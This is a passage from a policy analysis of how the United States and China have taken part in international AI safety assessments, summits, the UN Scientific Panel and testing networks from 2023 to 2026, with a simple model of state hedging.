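| 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | Endorse |

The state loses less by attending than by staying out when 1 + 3p is below 8p, which means p is above 0.2. It loses less by attending than by endorsing when 1 + 3p is below 2 + p, which means p is below 0.5. The state therefore hedges when p is between 0.2 and 0.5. On these numbers, hedging should be most common when an assessment might come to matter but does not yet, and some hedgers should endorse the assessment as its influence grows.

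Now suppose that the state loses 3 + p by endorsing, perhaps because domestic companies object more strongly. It then loses more by endorsing than by attending for every p below 1, and at p = 1 it loses 4 either way. The sponsors could no longer win this state's endorsement by making the assessment more influential. They would have to reduce the loss from endorsing, for instance by letting governments back particular findings instead of a whole report.

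Under the original costs, a state might also have reason to wait. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 and expects to find out which within a year. If it had to choose now, it would use the average of 0.4 and attend, at a cost of 2.2. If it could wait for the answer, it would either stay out at a cost of 0.8 or endorse at a cost of 2.7, which averages 1.75. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than the 0.45 difference. A waiting state should then stay out or endorse once it knows p. A state for which endorsing costs 3 + p would keep attending even if p turned out to be 0.7.

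The example leaves out any benefit from the findings themselves, such as a disaster that a government avoids because it read the report. It also treats p as fixed, although a great power's own choice would affect it. Suppose p is 0.4 if neither great power endorses, 0.6 if one does and 0.7 if both do. Neither will endorse first, because endorsing alone costs 2.6 and only attending costs 2.2. But if one did endorse, the other would follow, because endorsing would then cost 2.7 and only attending 2.8. Two governments in this situation could hedge for years, each partly because the other does.

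### Strategy or disorganisation?

The calculation also assumes that a government acts as a single actor. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to doubt this in both capitals. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about testing AI models lack the power to make decisions, and those who have that power lack the technical knowledge. A technical agency in such a government can send people to meetings, but nobody may have clear authority to endorse the results, so the government can appear to be hedging even if no one decided to.

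A state can also appear to hedge because an election changed its policy. If it signs under one president and refuses under the next, its record looks mixed even though neither president chose to hedge. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the second Trump administration dropped earlier American efforts to secure global commitments on responsible AI. Participation can also begin well below the top of a government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's main AI safety body to a small group of scientists and to policy entrepreneurs with international connections.

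Public statements do little to show which of these explanations is right. Kuik points out that governments almost never describe their own policy as hedging, because the word sounds evasive and reveals distrust of the other side. Researchers have to infer hedging from other evidence, and Kuik does so from the defence white papers of Australia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Kuik also headed the team that wrote Malaysia's first such paper, so the interpretation draws on inside knowledge but is less independent.

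Timing can help distinguish between explanations for a state's partial participation. If the state is hedging, its participation should change with the stakes, for example when a rival endorses the assessment or a legislature starts to cite it. If the cause is a change of government, participation should shift sharply soon after the handover, probably in forums unrelated to AI as well. If the bureaucracy is divided, its parts should contradict each other at the same time, as when one ministry nominates an expert while another opposes the panel. Written instructions to delegates would be better evidence than any of these patterns, but governments seldom release them while they still matter.

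These explanations can also be true together. Kuik concludes that international conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain the form it takes. Tran describes delay as a sensible response to uncertainty, without assuming that the governments planned it. The clearest test would be a government that put one agency in charge of frontier AI, gave it the technical staff and authority it needed, and had the same leaders throughout. If that government kept attending but still declined to endorse, disorganisation would be a poor explanation.

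## How has the United States taken part?

The United States helped start the International AI Safety Report, but since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the federal government has withheld its support from the report's second edition and voted against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel. But it has also signed a global declaration on AI, sent an official to speak at the UN's Global Dialogue and continued technical work with other governments. American scientists and companies have kept contributing to the assessments.

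### Support under Biden

Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the institute's goals at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to Werner's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The US government also nominated an adviser, Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department, to the first full edition of the Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025. British and French ministers wrote the forewords. The administration that nominated Khan favoured the project, but the report contains no American endorsement of its findings.

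The writing period ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out the month Trump took office. American support for the first edition was therefore a Biden policy, and is little evidence of what Trump's officials thought of the report.

### The change in 2025

The new administration made its position public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that success in AI would come from building, not from "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* He also warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty*. The United States then declined to sign the summit statement, a non-binding pledge to make AI inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. About 60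 countries signed it, including China, according to the technology site eWeek.

Britain also refused to sign the Paris text, while its officials were helping to run the Safety Report's secretariat. The text set out policy aims and contained no findings about risk, so a government could evidently reject it and still want shared evidence.

Over the next few months, the administration removed the word "safety" from much of its work on AI. In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. In June, the department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund, the institute's mission also changed, from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing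 American innovation. But CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities, and the White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, directed it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

The plan also supported "likeminded nations working together" on AI, but said that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or standards influenced by Chinese companies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the passage. These objections are to rules and standards, not to how experts have described the risks, so the plan did not rule out support for a scientific assessment that recommends no policies.

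A month later, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States could have asked for a vote but did not. But in September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports the speech and adds that no American officials spoke that week at AI Safety Connect, a nearby event where Chinese and other experts discussed red lines for AI. Neither of the new UN bodies had any power to control AI, so Kratsios was objecting to something they might become.

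### Three decisions in February 2026

#### The Safety Report

The United States hedged on the second edition of the Safety Report, which appeared in early February 2026. Bengio confirmed that the country had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one.

The Commerce Department did not explain the decision when a journalist asked. American officials may have disliked a particular finding, which would suggest a disagreement about the evidence, but none has publicly identified a finding that the government disputes. They may instead have been avoiding international commitments in general, regardless of the evidence. This is plausible because the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

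#### The vote on the UN Panel

On 12 February, the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's 40 members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

According to the United Nations record, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, stated a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two more objections: the United States would not cede authority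 over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

The complaint about overreach came late, since the United States had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier. Other governments still rely on that agreement. In June 2026, India's ambassador reminded the Panel's co-chairs that member states had adopted its terms by consensus (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The worry about ceding authority also does not fit a panel that can only publish reports. Authoritarian governments could still try to influence those reports, but the Panel's two Chinese members and one Russian member could not outvote the other 37.

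The complaint about transparency is better founded. The UN did not publish the candidates' declarations of interest, and independent critics later objected to this too. But the United States opposed the whole list instead of making its support conditional on disclosure. The list included two Americans: Vipin Kumar, a data-mining researcher at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

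The United States was not boycotting every UN body of experts. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates how the UN system works, and nobody asked for a vote on his appointment.

#### The Delhi summit

The following week, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The delegates included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In his speech there, Kratsios complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI, and warned other countries against international efforts that were "purely symbolic"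 or that sacrificed national self-determination.

The United States then signed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* counted 86 countries and two international organisations among the signatories. Three weeks later, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) counted 91 countries and organisations besides the United States, possibly because some signed late. China, Russia and Iran also signed, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, so the United States was willing to join authoritarian governments in a statement on AI.

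The Delhi text probably suited the administration better than the Paris one because it emphasised wide adoption and economic growth and described its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding. Brookings suggests that the United States may be open to cooperation on such terms while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The signature alone is weak evidence for this, because signing required almost nothing of the government. But in the same month that it signed a text its own diplomats could help negotiate, the United States declined to back one expert assessment and voted against the members of another, and it could not control the wording of either.

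### Continued engagement

American work with other governments on testing AI is better evidence of continued interest. The United States remained in the international network of AI safety institutes, alongside eight other countries and the EU. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that, like CAISI's new one, omits "safety". Brookings reports that CAISI still convenes it. The members try to improve the methods for evaluating AI systems, which both assessments rely on for much of their evidence.

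Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, suggested in early June 2026 that this cooperation could widen, Nextgov reports. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Helberg described the aim as identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination" and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Governments would need some agreement about the evidence to choose which harms deserve joint action, although they could reach it privately among allies.

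The United States also has its own evidence from testing unreleased models, so it needs a published synthesis less than almost any other government does. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before releasing them. According to Brookings, participation is voluntary, the process for deciding which models qualify is classified, and the order does not directly mention testing.

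In July, the United States took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the forum that Kratsios had criticised in Delhi. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, while many other countries sent ministers. According to the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Strickland called for wider adoption of AI and said that industry was "intimately aware" of where the technology was heading, while government was not. The UN Panel had also found that governments know too little about the strongest models, but its answer was independent scientific evidence. Strickland said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that was agile enough.

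Strickland did not repeat the attack on global governance, and the transcribed remarks do not mention the Panel's report. Speakers for the EU and Ireland welcomed the report's contribution in the same session. The American speech was a mild example of working-level attendance.

Trump's statements changed during the autumn. In September 2026, the Associated Press quoted him calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, he took a softer line, with Reuters quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned, at talks with China's president in Shenzhen,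 that regulation could hamper innovation.

Trump's position on regulation moved only slightly, but his apparent change of view about the risks could matter more for a shared assessment. Someone who accepts guardrails concedes that there is a danger, rather than disputing the evidence for it by calling it a hoax. However, Trump has not connected his new tone to either assessment, and a few remarks to reporters and foreign leaders are not a settled policy.

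### American scientists and companies

The government's decisions did not stop Americans from working on the assessments. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, nine of them at American universities, including Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Seven of the 24 senior advisers were also affiliated with American universities. In the first edition, 12 of the 30 writers were at American universities, and four of those 12 returned for the second. The decline may have nothing to do with government policy, because the second edition left out several topics the first had covered and so needed different specialists. Affiliations are also an imperfect guide to nationality, since American universities employ many foreign researchers.

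Company participation grew slightly. OpenAI was the only main developer that reviewed the second edition but not the first, and it joined just as the US government withdrew its backing.

The difference was visible in Geneva as well. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke on the same day as Strickland and argued that the UN and two of its agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, had essential roles in governing AI. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) summarises both speeches. Companies have their own reasons to take part. As reviewers, they can correct mistakes about their products and argue for gentler wording, and those that sell in many countries may prefer one international forum to dozens of national ones.

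Scientists and companies can supply much of what an assessment needs, including expertise, published research and some test results, but they can't nominate a government adviser or vote to renew the Panel. They also can't share what federal agencies learn from confidential tests, so the government's absence could still reduce the evidence available to the writers.

### Three explanations

#### Objection to UN authority

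American officials mostly explain their position as a defence of national sovereignty against the UN. This explanation fits the vote on the Panel and Kratsios's speeches. It is also consistent with signing the Delhi declaration, which gave no international body authority over AI.

The explanation does not cover the Safety Report, which Britain sponsors and which has no authority over anyone. The Paris statement was not a UN document either. If the United States objects to all international bodies, it is hard to see why it stayed in the testing network. If it objects only to bodies that govern and accepts technical cooperation, it should have accepted the Safety Report too.

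#### Protection of a commercial lead

Much of Kratsios's Delhi speech promoted American AI. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms lived abroad. He also announced new ways to finance purchases of American AI by developing countries. A government trying to sell a technology has a clear reason not to endorse a long report on its dangers. At the UN, the American delegate also said that such technologies would determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century.

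But the leading American companies helped review the Safety Report, so they do not seem to have seen it as a serious threat to their business. The government itself has also restricted their sales. The Commerce Department placed limits on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted those limits on 30 June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach to controlling powerful models "volatile".

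The restrictions upset the foreign customers whom Kratsios had courted in Delhi. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, recalled in a Brookings commentary that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because the pre-release review of Mythos was at first open only to Americans. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the later cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. The administration was evidently willing to lose some sales when it saw a security risk. That makes a purely commercial motive less likely, although the administration could still be protecting a broader strategic lead over China.

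#### Change of administration

The timing fits a change of government better than either of the other explanations. The refusal in Paris came three weeks after Trump's inauguration, and the administration also withdrew from international bodies that had nothing to do with AI. If the main cause were the UN's authority or the size of the American lead, policy should have changed when one of those did, but neither changed much in January 2025.

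The change of president explains when American policy shifted, but not everything that followed. The new administration refused to sign in Paris but later signed in Delhi, and the president went from talking of a "hoax" to talking of guardrails within two months. Commercial and sovereignty concerns may explain some of these choices, because the Delhi text promoted adoption and created no regulator. Others may reflect poor coordination. The Commerce Department's reversal over Anthropic's models suggests that the government had not settled its own view of the risks, which would make it harder to endorse an outside assessment.

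The change of administration probably explains most of the break with Biden's policy. The objection to UN authority also helps considerably to explain the February vote. The commercial motive is clearest in what the United States chose to promote abroad, and there is weaker evidence that this motive kept the government from backing the Safety Report.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But the president still decides how the United States votes at the UN and whether it nominates an adviser to the Safety Report. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

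| Explanation | Effect of the new Congress | Renewal of the UN Panel | Next Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to UN authority | Small, since the president directs diplomacy | The United States opposes it | The United States could nominate an adviser, because the UN does not run the report |
| Protection of a commercial lead | Potentially large, if Congress passes binding rules for American companies | Depends on whether the Panel's findings threaten sales | The United States returns if companies or foreign customers want it to |
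| Change of administration | Small until a new president takes office in January 2029 | The United States opposes it | The United States stays out until then |

If the United States adopted binding AI rules, American companies that had to follow them would want foreign competitors to face similar costs. The government would then have a reason to support common evidence about which risks justify such rules. Without new legislation, that incentive would be much weaker.

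Congress could also use the assessments without the president's endorsement. A committee could call the American scientists who wrote the Safety Report to testify, question officials about its findings, or cite it in a bill. The findings would then influence American policy even though the executive branch had declined to back them.

The next Safety Report is a better test of these explanations than the Panel's renewal. Two of the three predict American opposition at the UN, so another "no" vote would do little to distinguish between them. If Trump's officials nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, that would suggest they mainly objected to the UN. If they stayed out again and a new president rejoined in 2029, the change of administration would be the better explanation.

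## How has China taken part?

China has backed more of the international process than the United States has. It attended all four AI summits from 2023 to 2026, signed the main declaration at three of them, nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and voted for the members of the UN Scientific Panel. But these steps required little change at home, and the one declaration it did not sign was the most specific of the four.

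### Summits, experts and votes

| Occasion | What China did | What the text contained |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | A warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | A plan to develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Broad aims, and support for creating the UN Panel |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | Voted in favour | The list of 40 Panel members |
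| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Several voluntary projects |

Britain thought it critical to have China at Bletchley and invited it despite considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China usually prefers to discuss such matters at the UN, and weeks before the summit it had published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported creating an international AI institution within the UN framework. It still signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

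Six months later, China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul. They joined the discussions on AI safety, but China is not on the list of 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement with the EU. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* gives the list but does not explain China's absence. The signatories agreed to work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They named two such capabilities: helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also agreed to support future editions of the Safety Report.

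China was also absent from the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but this is weaker evidence of its position because most other governments were absent too. The participants were the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU.

Nine months after Seoul, a new association of Chinese research institutions, described below, called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Beijing may therefore have objected less to the idea of thresholds than to the forum, or to committing itself to a programme of work with a deadline, since the Seoul signatories wanted proposals ready for discussion by the Paris summit.

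The Paris and Delhi declarations were easier to sign. In the AI Action Summit (2025) statement, governments reaffirmed their commitment to starting the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which suited China's preference for the UN. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" but did not mention weapons or loss of control. In the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary frameworks and platforms. China also had some influence over the Delhi texts. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University sat on one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on the final documents, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). Vice Minister of Science and Technology Chen Jiachang emphasised capacity-building for developing countries in his plenary speech.

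China chose Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the Safety Report's advisory panel, according to the UK government's membership list. Zeng, one of the Chinese scientists most alarmed about AI, has told the UN Security Council that it could cause human extinction and has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. A government that wanted to play down the dangers would probably have picked someone else. But Zeng is an academic, so his comments on a draft do not commit any ministry. India and Brazil also nominated academics, while the American on the list was a Commerce Department lawyer.

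At least three other people with Chinese ties worked on the first full edition. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, was one of the writers. China also nominated an adviser to the second edition, but no Chinese minister wrote a foreword. The state-owned newspaper China Daily covered that edition favourably, highlighting the passages on China's open models, the government's AI safety framework and a safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies. This coverage brought the report to more readers, but it was selective and is not a government endorsement of the findings.

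At the UN, China voted for the Panel's members. According to the UN record, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said it regretted that anyone had called a vote. The two Chinese members, Jian Wang and Haitao Song, have backgrounds in applying technology in industry. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, and Song runs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Guterres drew up the list of members, so their selection is weak evidence of Beijing's priorities.

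A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), gives some idea of what Chinese scholars valued in the Panel's first report. It praises the Panel for not treating AI simply as a threat and for putting developing countries at the centre of governance. It also calls for more work on chip export controls, over which China has an obvious grievance against the United States.

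### A safety institute without a ministry

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which called for early warning thresholds, launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Eight institutions founded it, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

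The association's best-known figures are well connected in government. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Zeng. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public advocate, although Singer and colleagues did not find her name on the association's website.

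They interviewed dozens of people about how CnAISDA was formed. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's AI safety institute, and some put up websites presenting themselves as such. Zeng announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network". Making CnAISDA a coalition let the government include the competitors without choosing between them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the structure alone does not show that Beijing was avoiding responsibility.

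The government's role in the association is less clear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has confirmed this. But no ministry has publicly taken charge of the association. In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. By comparison, the British institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

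This arrangement lets Beijing take part in technical discussions without being bound by them. Suppose scholars from CnAISDA and a foreign institute agreed that no developer should release a model able to copy itself onto other computers. The government could turn that into a rule, ignore it, or describe it as the opinion of some professors. It would be harder to disown the agreement if a ministry official had made it.

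The ambiguity also helps the scientists. They gain access to foreign counterparts and more influence at home without winning a bureaucratic fight over who regulates AI. Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mainly by raising the standing of the people and institutions in it. They also note that the English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order, possibly to suit the two audiences.

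CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai with more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, would take over CnAISDA's role. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the association as "representing China" in exchanges with other safety institutes.

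### Outside the testing network

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

China's absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is poor evidence that it is hedging. China had no national institute when the network began in 2024, and the members may not want it to join. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, warned that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. It is unclear whether China has sought membership.

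Individual members have dealt with Chinese organisations separately. Singapore worked with BAAI on adversarial testing of AI models, and the British institute has approached Chinese groups. Cooperation with Americans is harder. In March 2025, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing does not forbid conversation, but lawyers may struggle to say when a technical discussion becomes a technology transfer.

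In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Chinese testers can read it but had no vote on it. The same month, one of CnAISDA's founders, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched its own initiative to pool testing resources worldwide, Brookings reports. If the two groups developed incompatible tests, the writers of a shared assessment would struggle to compare Chinese and American models. So far there is some evidence of compatibility, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the British institute's evaluation software.

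### Promises and practice

Three Chinese companies have joined the safety commitments that 16 companies from several countries first made at the Seoul summit. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks setting out how they would measure severe risks and what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. Zhipu AI was among the original 16, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the time of the Paris summit. By the second half of 2025, none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers. They add that compliance was patchy worldwide, not only in China.

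In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published commitments closely resembling those from Seoul, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign the second version. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* relies on "industry self-regulation", so a company can apparently drop out without penalty, as DeepSeek may have done.

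Chinese evaluators have made more visible progress. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese testers had mostly neglected, such as strategic deception and help with biological or chemical weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that Chinese testing had become more like American and British testing, in both the risks studied and the methods. But neither organisation can make commercial developers follow the framework.

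Concordia AI has since expanded its monitoring. In August 2026, its newsletter, Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China* (2026), reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In September, it covered the staged release of GLM-5.3 by Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories. A staged release gives developers a chance to find problems before everyone has the model, so this is at least a change in Zhipu's behaviour.

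Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) give a less encouraging picture in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. They report that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving them with too little computing power for testing. A shortage could well limit testing, but Chinese companies also want the chips for commercial reasons, so they have an interest in making this argument.

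### The same risks in Chinese policy

The Safety Report divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as damage to jobs or privacy. All three appear in Chinese policy documents, but the government has been much readier to legislate on some dangers than others.

China's binding AI rules are mostly about content. They cover recommendation algorithms, deepfake labelling and, since 2023, generative AI. Providers of generative AI must carry out security assessments, mainly to keep politically sensitive material out of the output. This is censorship, and it has little to do with the systemic risks in the Safety Report. The official explanation of a 2024 Communist Party decision to create an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" came closer to those risks, referring to employment and privacy.

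China has mostly discussed catastrophic AI risks in documents without legal force. A government white paper in late 2025 discussed the risk of misuse when AI is combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* calls it apparently the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight this risk, but suggests its writers may have wanted to advertise China's role in an international workshop on the subject. Emergency response guidelines from the same period mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

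Loss of control has a longer history in Chinese policy. In 2021, a science ministry body issued ethical norms calling for AI always to remain under human control. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". In September 2026, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and the national cybersecurity standards committee issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs describes its yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law.

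These similarities do not show that Chinese officials used the Safety Report. The 2021 norms came out before the report existed, and many governments and researchers were discussing the same dangers. The Chinese framework has also had some influence on the report, since the 2026 edition describes the framework's second version.

### What does Beijing want?

MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, sees signs of real concern in statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, which it collects in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition" at Davos in 2025. In 2023, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop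 button at critical moments".

MIRI's collection is good evidence that senior officials know about these risks and are willing to discuss them. But MIRI set out to find promising statements, and most of those from officials were addressed to foreign audiences. The scientists are more convincing because they have given similar warnings at home. For example, Yao said at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The Politburo session is also stronger evidence than a speech at Davos, because it concerned what the Chinese state should build.

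Singer and colleagues accept that the scientists are sincere, but think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's design supports this view, because it got an English website before it got testers and a budget, and a government chiefly worried about dangerous models would have provided those first. China's choices at the summits also fit, since it signed the broad texts but not the one with a specific programme. China already had experts in both existing assessments but ran neither, so the same motive may also explain why the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, announced its own annual reports on frontier AI safety, with the first due at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen.

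Prestige explains the domestic documents less well. Few foreign diplomats read what a Chinese standards committee publishes, so adding loss of control to it would be an inefficient way to impress them. But the regulator's warning and the new framework came out in September 2026, in the weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump, so officials may have had both domestic and foreign audiences in mind.

Chinese policymakers may also be waiting for proof that very capable AI is near. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers tend to define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. They reported that regulators still cared mainly about controlling information, and they expected proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI to make little progress. A government with those views might sensibly build monitoring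 and emergency systems, which cost little, and put off rules that would slow its companies. Singer and colleagues think a major incident could quickly shift attention from promoting innovation to managing risk.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on exports of advanced AI models. Officials would have less reason to restrict these exports if they thought powerful AI was far off, although they may only want to protect commercial secrets. The regulator's September warning also came only weeks after the visitors to Shanghai found little official interest in loss of control. Either official views were changing quickly, or the visitors had met people from a different part of the system.

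The second possibility is likely, because Asia Society's roadmap shows authority over frontier AI spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military. These bodies may have different motives. The foreign ministry gains most from international standing, while the internet regulator would have to answer for an AI accident in China.

On present evidence, a desire for international standing best explains China's diplomacy up to 2025, including the design of CnAISDA. Domestic documents since then suggest that official concern has grown, but they are also consistent with a government preparing for a danger it still considers distant. A legal duty to test new models for loss of control or help with biological weapons would be much stronger evidence of concern. Beijing has so far been reluctant to impose the costs of such a duty on companies such as DeepSeek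 and Alibaba, and a government seeking only prestige would have easier ways to gain it.

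## How do states gain leverage by setting the agenda?

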